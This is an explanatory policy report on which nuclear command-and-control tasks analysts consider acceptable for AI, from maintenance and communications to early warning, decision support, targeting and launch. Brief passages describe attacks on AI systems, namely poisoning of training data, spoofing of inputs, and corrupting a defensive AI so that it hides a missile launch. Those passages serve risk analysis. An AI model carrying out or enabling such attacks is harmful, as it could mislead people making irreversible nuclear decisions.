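# Which nuclear command and control tasks could AI safely perform?

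## The tasks of nuclear command and control and the kinds of AI proposed for them

Nuclear command and control (NC2) is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from managing and planning for them in peacetime to deciding on and ordering their use. In the United States, only the president can order their use. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the facilities, equipment, networks, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the "ways" and NC3 the "means". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reports that, by some estimates, American NC3 includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. NC3 must also meet two competing demands, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command,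 Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe as an "always/never" requirement: crews must always be able to carry out a valid launch order, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

Many analysts judge the use of artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control task by task. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, judged AI relatively low in risk for keeping communications running and supporting decisions, but so risky for automated retaliatory launch that states should avoid it. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, sees clear value in AI for warhead design and weapon safety but wants to leave the launch decision to people. Analysts differ in how they rate the tasks in between. Judging AI by task assumes that analysts can tell which tasks are acceptable and which are dangerous, and that a system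 installed for one task will not change how people carry out another.

### The five functions

US doctrine divides NC2 into five functions. The table below describes each in plain words, following Shanahan's definitions, and gives the task's everyday name. The last column lists uses of AI discussed by Hruby and Miller and in two primers from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank: *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) and *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025).

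| Function in US doctrine | What it covers | Task | Uses of AI under discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces | Supply and maintenance | Predicting equipment failures |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for using nuclear weapons | Targeting | Re-ranking targets and generating strike options as intelligence changes |
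| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Intelligence sorting; early warning | Flagging unusual activity in imagery; combining satellite and radar data |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about using nuclear weapons | Decision support | Summarizing a crisis; comparing courses of action |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to execute or terminate a strike, or to disable weapons | Launch | Retaliating automatically |
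| None: runs through all five | Moving data, advice and orders between sensors, leaders and forces | Communications | Detecting cyberattacks; rerouting messages around damage |

The fit is loose in places. Communications is not a function at all in this scheme, since every function depends on it. Situation monitoring, meanwhile, takes in two very different jobs. One tool might flag odd vehicle movements in last week's satellite photographs, and another might report twenty missiles on their way to North Dakota. Analysts have days to notice a mistake by the photograph tool and minutes to notice a mistake by the missile tool. Another official list does separate them. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the functions in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where "detection, warning, and attack characterization" stands as a function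 of its own. (Attack characterization means estimating an attack's size, origin, type and targets.)

"Warning" has more than one meaning. Early warning here means detecting a missile launch, reporting it and working out what is under attack. Strategic warning is a judgment, based on intelligence and made hours to months ahead, that an adversary may be preparing to strike. Saltini and colleagues also use "strategic warning" for the sensor network, so a proposal to use AI in strategic warning can refer to either job. Even with clear definitions, Cortino and Murphy expect the five functions to become hard to separate in a crisis, when leaders have little time and conflicting information.

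### From a suspected launch to an order

The tightest time limits in the debate come from the scenario of a large Russian missile attack on the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the American procedure minute by minute. Blair was a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of fast-launch postures.

About one minute after the missiles lift off, infrared satellites detect their hot exhaust and send the data to warning centers. The main ones are at North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces. By minute 4, the teams there must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. They have to tell a launch from solar glare, the aurora or interference, and then a threatening launch from a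 harmless one. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted STRATCOM manual from 2011, which states that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero. For short-range missiles fired at troops abroad, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on the United States, the manual requires warning that is "unambiguous" as well as timely.

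If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers onto a conference line between minutes 4 and 9. The STRATCOM commander then has about a minute to describe the threat, present the response options and their likely casualties, and recommend an option. Between minutes 10 and 15, ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted impact areas.

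The radar check gives the warning dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two sensor types that work on different physical principles, so that whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes a process with four steps. In surveillance, sensors detect and report an event. In correlation, staff combine the reports with each other and with intelligence. In warning, they check the validity of the result by voice with the sensor sites. In assessment, NORAD's commander uses sensor data and personal judgment to estimate how likely it is that an attack is under way.

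Accounts differ on how early the two sensors must agree. Saltini and colleagues write that the American system raises an alert only after two independent sensors have detected a threat. In Blair's timetable, the president has joined the call and heard the strike options before the radars detect anything. Hays also allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president. If Blair and Hays are right, a false alarm can reach the president despite dual phenomenology, which then gives the president a chance to learn partway through deliberating that the alarm was false.

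The president has until about minute 17 to choose. Staff in the Pentagon's war room then check the president's identity against a code and send the launch order by minute 20. The order is an encrypted message half the length of a tweet, according to Blair. Crews authenticate it by minute 22. Missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads explode on American soil between minutes 27 and 30.

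This option, launch under attack, means launching a retaliatory strike after warning of an attack but before most of its warheads arrive. The United States adopted the posture in 1979, according to an article in War on the Rocks. Global Zero (2020) calls the same thing "launch on warning", while Hays reserves "launch under attack" for a response that waits for the first detonations. The hurry is to save the missiles in silos, which an attacker can find and destroy. In Blair's timeline, submarines start firing at minute 35 and bombers about eight hours or more after the attack began, so neither would fire before the incoming warheads arrive.

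Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two to three minutes at best to weigh the options. Blair's timetable allows about seven minutes between the briefing and the order, but only two, from minute 15 to minute 17, if the radars report at the end of their window. The decision to launch is final because no one can call a missile back, as the Carnegie Endowment (2019) stresses.

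Other nuclear decisions would allow different amounts of time. Hays notes that submarine-launched or hypersonic missiles might leave only minutes of warning in total. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, distinguishes windows of minutes from windows of hours or a few days. It also points out that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information, although in some circumstances waiting would leave the country worse off. An AI tool that would be useless or dangerous in a two-minute window might be reasonable in a two-day one, so a rating for "decision support" means little unless the analyst specifies the window.

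Russia and China handle some of these tasks differently, as far as outsiders know. At NORAD, analysts check a satellite detection before political leaders hear of it. Hruby and Miller report that in Russia the warning goes to the leadership automatically, while a duty officer reports through a separate channel and can argue that the warning is an error and should go no further. Russia also has Perimeter, a semi-automated retaliation system from the Soviet period, which analysts widely believe still needs a person's authorization to launch. China has not published its warning procedure. In 2021 Hruby and Miller described its early warning as wholly ground-based and said Russia was helping it with a system that probably included satellites. Saltini and colleagues add that China has little Cold War hardware to work around, so it can adopt new technology faster.

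### Four kinds of AI

"AI in early warning" could mean a program that engineers would have recognized in the 1970s or a neural network whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. The kind of AI matters at least as much as the choice of task.

Rule-based software follows "if-then" instructions that people wrote. Mishra and Reiner call such systems deterministic because the same input always gives the same output. Missile warning systems already use this kind of software to identify launches and trajectories, and aircraft autopilots use it too. Expert systems, a more elaborate form, apply rules to a stored body of specialist knowledge. All of these systems fail when something happens that no rule covers. Engineers can then read the rules and find the gap, which helps to explain why nuclear planners have historically preferred such systems.

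With machine learning, people supply examples and an algorithm finds the patterns. The output is in effect a probability, based for instance on how closely a heat signature resembles those of past missile launches. Most current systems use neural networks, which pass the data through many layers of calculation. They can pick up regularities that no one could write down as a rule, but they fail, sometimes badly, on cases unlike their training examples. Examples for nuclear warning are scarce. Test launches supply real data on missile exhaust, but early warning systems rarely fail, so developers would have to simulate failures, and the system would be only as good as the simulation. Hruby and Miller also describe two ways for an adversary to exploit such a system. In data poisoning, the attacker slips misleading examples into the training data. In spoofing, the attacker alters an input, often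 too slightly for a person to notice, so that the system misclassifies it. When an output looks odd, inspecting the network's numbers may not show an engineer why it reached that result.

Language models are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text. They compose an answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of what came before. This lets one model summarize a cable, draft a list of options and argue against that list without being programmed separately for each task. Their errors read as fluently as their correct answers, so an invented sentence in an intelligence summary may be harder to notice than a garbled radar track. Shanahan, writing in September 2025, considered language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that bears on nuclear decisions. The criticism about brittleness may soon be outdated as the models improve. Shanahan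 also worried that staff far from any nuclear post could use a language model for a routine assessment that then feeds into nuclear planning with no note of where it came from, a risk that does not depend on how capable the models are.

An AI agent is usually a language model that is given a goal and works toward it in steps. It picks a step, carries it out with software tools, and uses the result to pick the next one, for as long as its operators let it run. An early mistake can therefore turn into an action, and later steps may build on it before anyone checks. Shanahan says that enforcing what an agent must never do is much harder than giving it a task. Mishra and Reiner expect military staffs to use teams of specialized agents that generate and compare courses of action in seconds. In such a team, one agent's output becomes another's input, so errors can also spread between agents.

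### Where people fit in

Analysts use three phrases to describe human involvement. A system with a human *in the loop* cannot complete an action until a person approves it. A system with a human *on the loop* acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. A system with a human *out of the loop* acts with no person involved.

The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" apply to single steps. The American launch sequence has people in the loop at many points: the warning teams, NORAD's commander, the president, and crews in which two people must act together. A government could loosen human control at one of those steps and leave the rest unchanged. Hruby and Miller cite February 2020 testimony to Congress in which General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then the head of US Northern Command, proposed something close to this. He favored a human on the loop, instead of in it, for detecting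 missiles, because machines are faster. The president would still have decided whether to launch, but based on a warning that no person had first approved.

Some of the slowness AI might remove is intentional. Hays describes permissive action links, the electronic locks that stop crews from arming most American weapons without the right codes, as a deliberate source of friction that allows a last human check.

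A human check also depends on the person doubting the machine at the right moments. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence conflicts with it. Hruby and Miller also describe the opposite error, the "trust gap", in which people dismiss a machine's advice because it contradicts their experience. Some of the research they cite suggests that users begin with too little trust and drift toward too much. Shanahan expects over-trust to be worst when time is short, evidence is ambiguous and stress is extreme, conditions that roughly match minutes 10 to 17 in Blair's timetable. Hruby and Miller report a general view that people and machines together are more reliable than machines alone, but they do not think a person's presence is enough to catch the machine's mistakes.

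## How analysts rate AI in each task

Analysts largely agree about AI in maintenance and in launch. They disagree most about early warning and decision support, because AI there could either improve the information that reaches leaders or mislead them when they have only minutes to decide.

### Where the ratings come from

The ratings are informed judgments that analysts have reached in different ways. None is based on a measured failure rate. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the evidence for an empirical assessment is missing because states have barely begun to bring AI into nuclear systems.

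Hruby and Miller relied mainly on published sources and their own knowledge of nuclear systems (Hruby had directed Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US nuclear weapons). They described uses of AI that they could imagine within ten years and plotted five of them on a chart by benefit and risk. Colors show the expected effect on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first. Green means probably stabilizing, yellow and orange call for careful thought, and red means probably destabilizing. The positions are relative, so the chart shows that automated retaliation is riskier than early warning, but not by how much.

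Other ratings come from meetings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a one-day unclassified workshop in February 2025 with 30 participants from government, universities, think tanks and philanthropy. The organizers describe which views were common but give no vote counts. They also include the papers participants read beforehand, which sometimes differ from the participants' conclusions. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, paid for the event.

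*AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023) covers countries beyond the United States. (Saltini was also the lead author of the 2025 primer from the Institute for Security and Technology.) The European Leadership Network, a pan-European think tank, commissioned reviews of the Chinese, French, Russian and British literature and held two workshops for the project. At the second, experts from those four countries and the United States played through two crises in which they believed an adversary had added AI to its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools.

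*Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) draws on regional workshops held by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Its best-known warning concerns the pace of adoption more than any single task. It says nuclear-armed states would be imprudent to rush to adopt AI, because immature AI could make weapons or supporting systems fail, or invite misuse, in ways that turn a crisis into an unintended nuclear war.

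The ratings are not fully independent because some of the analysts cite one another, so when several agree, they may partly be repeating one early judgment. Jon Wolfsthal, who directs the Global Risk Program at the Federation of American Scientists, cited Hruby on maintenance in a paper for the 2025 workshop and recommended *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), by Depp and Scharre of the Center for a New American Security. Saltini and colleagues repeatedly cite Hruby and Miller on targeting.

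Most outside analysts seem to take a negative view of AI in nuclear operations, strategy, and command and control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a search with the Perplexity chatbot that found several hundred works published since 2022, most of them negative. A chatbot's sample is only a rough guide, and this one left out the views of the US military, which include some of the most favorable. In March 2025, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of STRATCOM, told Congress that AI was central to modernizing NC3, according to Saltini and colleagues.

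### Supply and maintenance

A maintenance program would learn from past faults to predict when a part in a missile, radar or warhead is likely to fail, so that crews can replace it first. Participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that this carried little risk, and some thought it could make the arsenal safer. Wolfsthal's paper for the Federation of American Scientists uses such a program as the standard example of a tool that even a skeptic of nuclear automation might accept.

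The errors do fairly little harm. If the program misses a fault, a part breaks without warning, as parts do now. If it raises a false alarm, a technician opens the equipment and finds nothing wrong. Presenters at the workshop said cases like this are less worrying because people can check the output and have time to do so.

*Left of Launch*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, also places logistics and maintenance far from any launch decision, along with security and defense, intelligence and warning, and modeling and data analysis. The paper calls for risk management even in these areas, because machine learning could shape the design of the next ballistic missile or become part of the logistics network without senior leaders noticing.

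Hruby and Miller left maintenance off their chart, but they discuss two related uses. They see a large potential benefit in using AI to monitor the fences, cameras and sensors around nuclear weapons, but caution that it gives hackers a new way in. They also suggest using AI to diagnose faulty warning sensors. Diagnosing these sensors is nominally maintenance, but it needs more care than replacing a pump. If a program wrongly reported during a crisis that a radar was faulty, staff might discount one of the two sensors they need to confirm or dismiss an attack.

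### Communications

Hruby and Miller rate reliable communication highest on their chart, with the most benefit, the least risk and a stabilizing effect. They consider using AI to route messages and to defend the network against hackers.

The military now protects its messages largely by maintaining duplicate paths through space, the air and the ground. AI would monitor the whole network, choose the best path at each moment and set up new paths when links fail. Saltini and colleagues think people cannot do this fast enough during an attack.

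Quickly rerouting network traffic could reduce the risk of escalation as well as improve reliability. Many nuclear communication links also serve conventional forces, so an adversary might damage one while fighting a conventional war. American and Russian doctrine both hold that an attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Hruby and Miller argue that if the network quickly reroutes its traffic, leaders can manage the damage and have less reason to escalate.

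Saltini reaches a similar rating by asking how much it matters that no one can explain a neural network's output. It matters a great deal for a strategic recommendation but little for routing messages, because an operator can see whether a message arrived.

Cyber defense is harder to rate. Automated tools such as spam filters and intrusion detectors have been used in other fields since at least 2005. AI could run several detection methods at once and help to identify attackers by their habits. Hruby and Miller do not expect it to catch every attack, especially "zero-day" attacks, which exploit flaws that defenders do not yet know about. The defensive AI also becomes a target. An attacker who corrupted its algorithms or data might hide a missile launch, and a third party might feed in fake images of one. Hruby and Miller advise militaries to gain experience with such tools in less dangerous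 networks before installing them in NC3.

That installation may have begun. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) names NC3 cybersecurity as one area of continuing progress, but says that nuclear uses of AI rank below other Pentagon priorities.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also discussed using AI to help verify who sent a message and whether the signal is genuine. The low rating for routing should not carry over to this task. A routing failure delays or loses a valid order, while a faulty verification tool could accept a forged one, which the "never" half of the always/never requirement rules out. Participants also saw more risk in communications when they considered generative AI, which produces text, images or other media.

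### Intelligence sorting

Satellites, drones and listening posts collect far more than analysts can examine. AI would search and combine this material and mark items for a person to review. Hruby and Miller give the example of a crisis in which panic spreads on social media. An AI system could establish that no massive attack was under way, which could relieve the pressure to use nuclear weapons.

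A system that detects the right thing can still mislead through how it displays the result. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm that has learned to recognize a missile being fueled. If the screen reads "fueling", the analyst learns what the algorithm found and may look for more evidence. If it reads "preparing to launch", the software has added a conclusion to what the algorithm found. Wolfsthal makes the same point about color, contrasting a green box that reports fueling with a flashing red one that reports launch preparations. Designers might settle such details long before a crisis, with no nuclear commander involved.

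AI tools can be dangerous even when they work very well. Hruby and Miller call the ability to find mobile missiles destabilizing, even though it would give the country that has it more notice of an attack, because a government that feared for its hidden weapons might build more of them or plan to launch earlier in a crisis. Russia, China and North Korea all rely partly on road-mobile missiles that survive by hiding. CSIS describes vision models that could spot these launchers and direct satellites toward them. Horowitz adds drones that could follow launchers on land, and undersea sensors in narrow waters such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

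In the SIPRI paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Chernavskikh and Palayer (2025) also worry about AI outside nuclear forces. An autonomous conventional weapon that could destroy missile launchers threatens the other side's second strike, its ability to retaliate after an attack, whether or not NC3 uses AI.

Specialists differ on how soon AI could let navies find missile submarines. In ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who formerly led arms control policy at the National Security Council, said he did not think this was close. Chris McGuire, who formerly worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, said the United States could not count on submarines staying hidden for even the next five to ten years.

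Most ratings of AI for sorting intelligence are therefore conditional. Participants in the 2025 workshop grew more worried when discussing generative AI, which might invent evidence or sway an analyst's judgment. Shanahan's objection to language models in this work, described above, is similar. Neither objection addresses the danger that accurate tracking poses to the country being tracked.

### Early warning

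The simplest proposal would keep the present warning sequence and speed up parts of it. AI would help analyze data at the satellite and radar stations, then combine the results at NORAD with other intelligence. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the heat of earlier launches from the same place. Hruby and Miller also describe a bolder variant, in which the system could send its warning on satellite data alone if analysts had already seen preparations at the launch site, and add the radar's confirmation later. Leaders would gain time, but they would start deliberating before a second type of sensor had confirmed a launch.

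A more ambitious proposal would use AI to predict where hypersonic missiles are heading. These missiles maneuver in flight, and ground radars detect them late, so the Pentagon has considered linking dozens to hundreds of new satellites to track them. People could not process that much data in time, so AI would compare each missile's path so far with the paths its type can fly and its plausible targets. The predictions would improve as the system watched for longer, but waiting would leave leaders less time to decide. Developers would also have to train the system largely on simulated flights because few real ones exist.

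The main fear is a false warning that nobody can catch in time. Hruby and Miller write that a person may struggle to notice an error in the AI's result, or to work out an independent answer, before leaders have to act. They want warning systems that people can understand and that engineers test continuously. They wrote in 2021 that neither such systems nor the methods for testing them existed. AI has become far more capable since then, but that alone does not give officers more time to check its results.

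Analysts conclude that AI used with today's satellites and radars would probably be stabilizing if states managed the risks. They consider the effect uncertain with large new sensor networks, partly because rivals would interpret the same network differently. The United States would see it as a source of earlier warning of Russian hypersonic missiles. Russia, which says it built those missiles to get past American missile defenses, would see the network as a way to help shoot them down.

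Depp and Scharre are more favorable. They list better warning and detection among the main ways AI could reduce nuclear risk, provided people still exercise judgment. They also raise the idea of a "dual algorithm" rule, modeled on dual phenomenology, under which two AI systems with different algorithms and training data would have to agree. This would help against an attacker who had learned to fool one system, but would help less if both had been trained on simulations with the same mistaken assumptions.

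On ChinaTalk, McGuire went further, saying AI would be "hugely beneficial" to early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' policy proposal *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says better detection could strengthen deterrence, but only if the government also deals with automation bias, invented outputs, software flaws and threats to second-strike forces.

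In the crisis exercises that Saltini describes, many of the experts taking part chose to set the AI aside and rely on traditional systems for early warning and data analysis. They also stressed the value of a separate warning system that does not depend on the same AI data sources. This is limited evidence, since the exercises were games and officers who use an AI tool every day might come to trust it more.

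### Decision support

Decision support includes describing the situation and proposing responses. Conventional software already does some of each. Saltini and colleagues describe both programs that calculate where missiles will land and "what-if" tools that let commanders compare responses. AI could also recommend courses of action, with contingency plans, within moments.

Much of the calculation does not need AI. Hruby and Miller note that existing methods can estimate blast, radiation and casualties for a given target, weather and population. AI would be more useful for predicting how the adversary will respond. A program might play a crisis against itself many times, as game-playing programs do, and estimate where each option leads several moves later. But a nuclear crisis, unlike a game, has no fixed rules or clear winner. Hruby and Miller say this benefit depends on whether such training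 is possible and gives reliable results.

If it worked, leaders might see ways out that a hurried staff would miss. Hruby and Miller suggest that states promise to have every such system offer non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that during a nuclear war, AI could also help a president keep track of which targets still mattered and which were already gone. But he considered the choice to use nuclear weapons inherently political and did not want to reduce it to an analysis of targets.

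Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop placed decision support among the higher-risk tasks. They were most worried about AI that predicts an adversary's behavior, interprets its past positions or estimates how it sees American forces. No one can quickly check outputs like these. If a program misjudges how Moscow will respond to a limited strike, the error may come to light only after the strike, whereas a radar may expose a miscalculated missile path within minutes.

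Chernavskikh and Palayer add that a recommendation without visible reasons can bias a decision-maker toward acting. Wolfsthal raises a constitutional problem. Congress usually approves a president's senior advisers, which gives the public some check on who they are. An AI adviser has no such approval, and it is unclear how a president should weigh its advice against that of human advisers.

Saltini takes the strictest position, calling for nuclear-weapon states to agree quickly on a moratorium on high-risk models in NC3. Her main example is large language models, because they are opaque and unreliable. She proposes scoring each model's risk to decide which ones the moratorium would cover, so simpler software could stay in use. Language models have become much more reliable since she described them in 2023, but their opacity has proved harder to fix.

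### Targeting

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of NC3. Saltini and colleagues describe how AI might help. The system would start with a database of possible targets, including the location of each and intelligence about it. As new reports arrived, it would re-rank the targets by threat, importance and current position. It could then compare a new target with existing ones, assign a different missile or aircraft, and prepare the technical data for firing. Targeting officers would review the changes and approve or reject them. After a strike, the system would use satellite images and other sensors to estimate the damage and update the list.

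Such a system could generate options as well as revise them, because a strike option is largely a set of targets matched with weapons. Planners now prepare options in advance so that a president can choose from a menu. With adaptive targeting, the menu could change during the crisis. The officers who check it would then have minutes for work that now takes planners much longer.

Supporters hope for greater precision. Vaddi gave ChinaTalk the example of a mobile launcher somewhere in a forest. If the intelligence is out of date, planners might assign two or three nuclear weapons to it. With better tracking, they might need only one, or they might use a conventional weapon already circling nearby. He thought needing fewer nuclear weapons per target could eventually allow a smaller arsenal.

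The main technical problem with using AI for planning is data. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop said that AI would need large amounts of information about geography, threats and both sides' forces, and that this information should come from observation rather than theory. They rated planning and targeting as higher-risk, but they spent less time on targeting than on other tasks, so the targeting rating is based on less discussion.

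Hruby and Miller are less worried about AI in peacetime planning and war games, where they see clear benefits and manageable risks, partly because staff can learn there how people and machines work together. They do worry about a system that selects targets just before launch and chooses the plan most likely to get through missile defenses or achieve the main military objectives. Such a system optimizes the attack without requiring leaders to contemplate what the attack would do.

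Vaddi also described how a single approval could cover many later choices. A president might approve one option, "1A", against an adversary's nuclear forces, and autonomous weapons already in the region could then find and strike targets without further approval for each. Software would then determine much of what the attack consisted of after a human had decided to attack. Vaddi was speculating about a time perhaps 30 years away and noted that no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy now.

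Success at this task could also be destabilizing. Wolfsthal points out that Russia and China have long feared a "splendid strike", in which the United States destroys most of their nuclear weapons and uses missile defenses to stop the rest. Fast AI planning and good tracking together would make such a strike look more feasible, whether or not any American leader intended one.

### Launch

Hruby and Miller place automated retaliation at the highest risk on their chart and color it red. They see little reason to fight a nuclear war at machine speed when the main purpose of the weapons is to deter one. A false reading could lead directly to a nuclear attack. They cite risk researcher Anthony Barrett's warning that Russia's Perimeter system might mistake a meteorite strike for American nuclear explosions. They do not think a human in the loop would remove the danger, because that person would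 be prone to automation bias.

Depp and Scharre want the United States to promise explicitly that it will never build a "dead hand", an algorithm-based system with a standing order to launch. CSIS calls AI control over launch a future to avoid, and the workshop organizers at the Federation of American Scientists recommend barring AI from launch authority. A few American analysts do favor automation, and a later section covers their reasons.

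McGuire insisted on ChinaTalk that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. But he expected leaders to delegate many decisions after that, possibly including some about further nuclear use, and thought AI might make them.

The other red item on the chart is a fully autonomous nuclear weapon, one that could change course, find its own target or circle while waiting. Hruby and Miller propose banning such weapons. Depp and Scharre object in particular to nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. Launching a missile is a decision to strike, but a government could send out an armed drone as a signal and decide later whether to strike, relying on a radio link to control it in the meantime. These links sometimes fail, as in 2017, when a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles from southern Arizona to Denver after its operators lost contact.

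### The ratings side by side

The table sorts these analysts' judgments into "acceptable", "conditional" and "unacceptable", and gives the main condition where there is one. Few of the analysts use those words themselves.

| Task | Hruby and Miller, 2021 | Saltini, 2023 | Depp and Scharre, 2024 | Federation of American Scientists workshop, 2025 | CSIS | Vaddi and McGuire on ChinaTalk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
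| Supply and maintenance | Not rated | Not rated | Not rated | Acceptable | Conditional: manage the risks | Not rated |
| Communications | Acceptable after testing | Lower impact for routing | Not rated | Conditional: riskier with generative AI | Not rated | Not rated |
| Intelligence sorting | Conditional: check results before they reach NC3 | Not rated | Conditional: needs clear rules | Conditional: riskier with generative AI | Conditional: manage the risks | Acceptable |
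| Early warning | Conditional: safer with existing sensors | Conditional: needs verification and human oversight | Conditional: favorable, with safeguards | Acceptable if rule-based | Not rated | Acceptable |
| Decision support | Conditional on the chart; "relatively low risk" in the summary | Unacceptable for now with high-risk models | Conditional: needs clear rules | Conditional: higher risk | Not rated | Conditional: a human decides |
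| Targeting | Conditional: riskiest just before launch | Not rated | Not rated | Conditional: higher risk | Not rated | Conditional: a human decides on first use |
| Launch | Unacceptable | Unacceptable without human control | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable for first use |

The newest assessments have not produced a finer ranking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a second roundtable, held in February 2026. Experts there saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks of AI in NC3, and they considered how AI might lower nuclear risk.

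Governments' interest in AI does not match the analysts' ranking of the tasks. Saltini collected statements by officials and experts in the five countries about early warning, intelligence, decision support, targeting and communications. For each task, she found someone in every country who saw a use for AI. Officials in four of the five countries expressed interest in using it for targeting, which the 2025 workshop rated among the riskier tasks. Some of her sources discuss military AI in general, so they do not prove that any government plans to use it in nuclear targeting.

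### Why the middle ratings differ

Hruby and Miller give decision support two different ratings. Their executive summary gives it the low rating mentioned earlier, but their discussion of the chart groups it with early warning, as something with real benefits whose risks need close attention. Either rating can be right because the label covers so much. A display that gathers confirmed reports on one map might deserve the low rating, while a program that predicts for a president which option Moscow will tolerate needs at least the closer attention given to early warning.

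The gap between "relatively low risk" and "higher risk" also comes partly from a change in the technology under discussion. In 2021 Hruby and Miller considered rule-based software and machine learning, but not language models that can write an entire briefing. Participants in the 2025 workshop had seen such models.

Analysts also disagree about early warning partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop classed it as low-stakes because they were thinking of existing rule-based software that combines streams of data. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, was much more concerned in a paper for the same event. He argued that if an AI system reported that an adversary had launched a nuclear weapon, the people around it would be unlikely to contradict it. The two judgments are compatible because Aguirre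 was describing a system that delivers a conclusion rather than software that merges sensor data.

Horowitz presents three arguments against using AI in early warning: developers would have to train it on simulated attacks, adversaries might deceive it, and a military that trusted it might cut the number of watch officers. Horowitz also presents the opposing case that militaries have little reason to automate warning completely, because they test their systems strictly, want them to work, and serve leaders who dislike giving up control over escalation. This reply is fairly convincing about full automation but weaker on automation bias, which can mislead watch officers who are still at their posts.

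Analysts also dispute whether AI would give leaders more time. Hruby and Miller count longer decision time as a main benefit of faster warning, though they add that AI may not be the best way to get it. Some workshop participants feared that quick analysis might instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The Federation of American Scientists recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time, including changes in doctrine, before installing it. Its participants knew of no agreed US method for this comparison.

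According to Horowitz, a rating can also change while the task and the tool stay the same. People tend to expect too much of a new technology and miss its errors, then may trust it too little after it has improved. The rating can also depend on the country. A government that is confident its forces would survive a first strike has little reason to risk using immature AI, while one that expects to lose its missiles in the first half hour may accept a warning system that the other would reject.

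## Why an error matters more in some tasks than in others

A program that predicts equipment failures can be worth having even if half its alarms are false, but a missile warning program with the same record could start a war. Analysts rate the two differently mainly because their mistakes differ in how much damage they do, how long people have to notice them, and whether people can undo them. Analysts also consider whether developers have real data to train the system on and can test it well enough to learn how often it fails. Finally, they consider whether an adversary might try to deceive the system or feel threatened by it even if it never makes a mistake.

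### Lin's five principles

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on security and technology, proposes five principles for policymakers in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Lin thinks humans remain the most important element of nuclear command and control, and that promises to keep a human "in the loop" are too weak to protect that role. If AI ran the whole chain from the satellites to a confident recommendation, and the president then said yes or no, a human would be in the loop but would know only what the AI had supplied. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which nobody has defined precisely but which at least make people ask what the human is there to do.

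According to the second principle, governments should judge AI together with the rest of their nuclear posture, meaning their forces, doctrine and command arrangements. A country with missiles in silos has a reason to launch them on warning, so a false warning could start a nuclear war. If it gave up those missiles, the same software error would matter much less.

In the third principle, Lin concludes that countries should not rely on agreements to stop their adversaries from using AI against their nuclear forces, because compliance would be hard to verify. Satellites can photograph a missile silo, but an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running, and a determined government could disguise the code.

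They can do more about the risks of their own AI, which is the subject of the fourth principle. Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies are pursuing something similar, so the military can learn from their experience.
- People have enough time to review the output.
- People can compare the output with a clear ground truth, meaning facts that show whether it was right.
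- The rest of the system keeps working if the AI fails.
- An independent safeguard can limit the damage from the worst failures.

Finally, Lin argues that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously evaluates people who work with these weapons for signs of unreliability, such as financial trouble, drug misuse or security violations. AI could search the incoming records and flag items for a human reviewer. It could also help confirm the identity of people entering secure areas, for instance by their gait.

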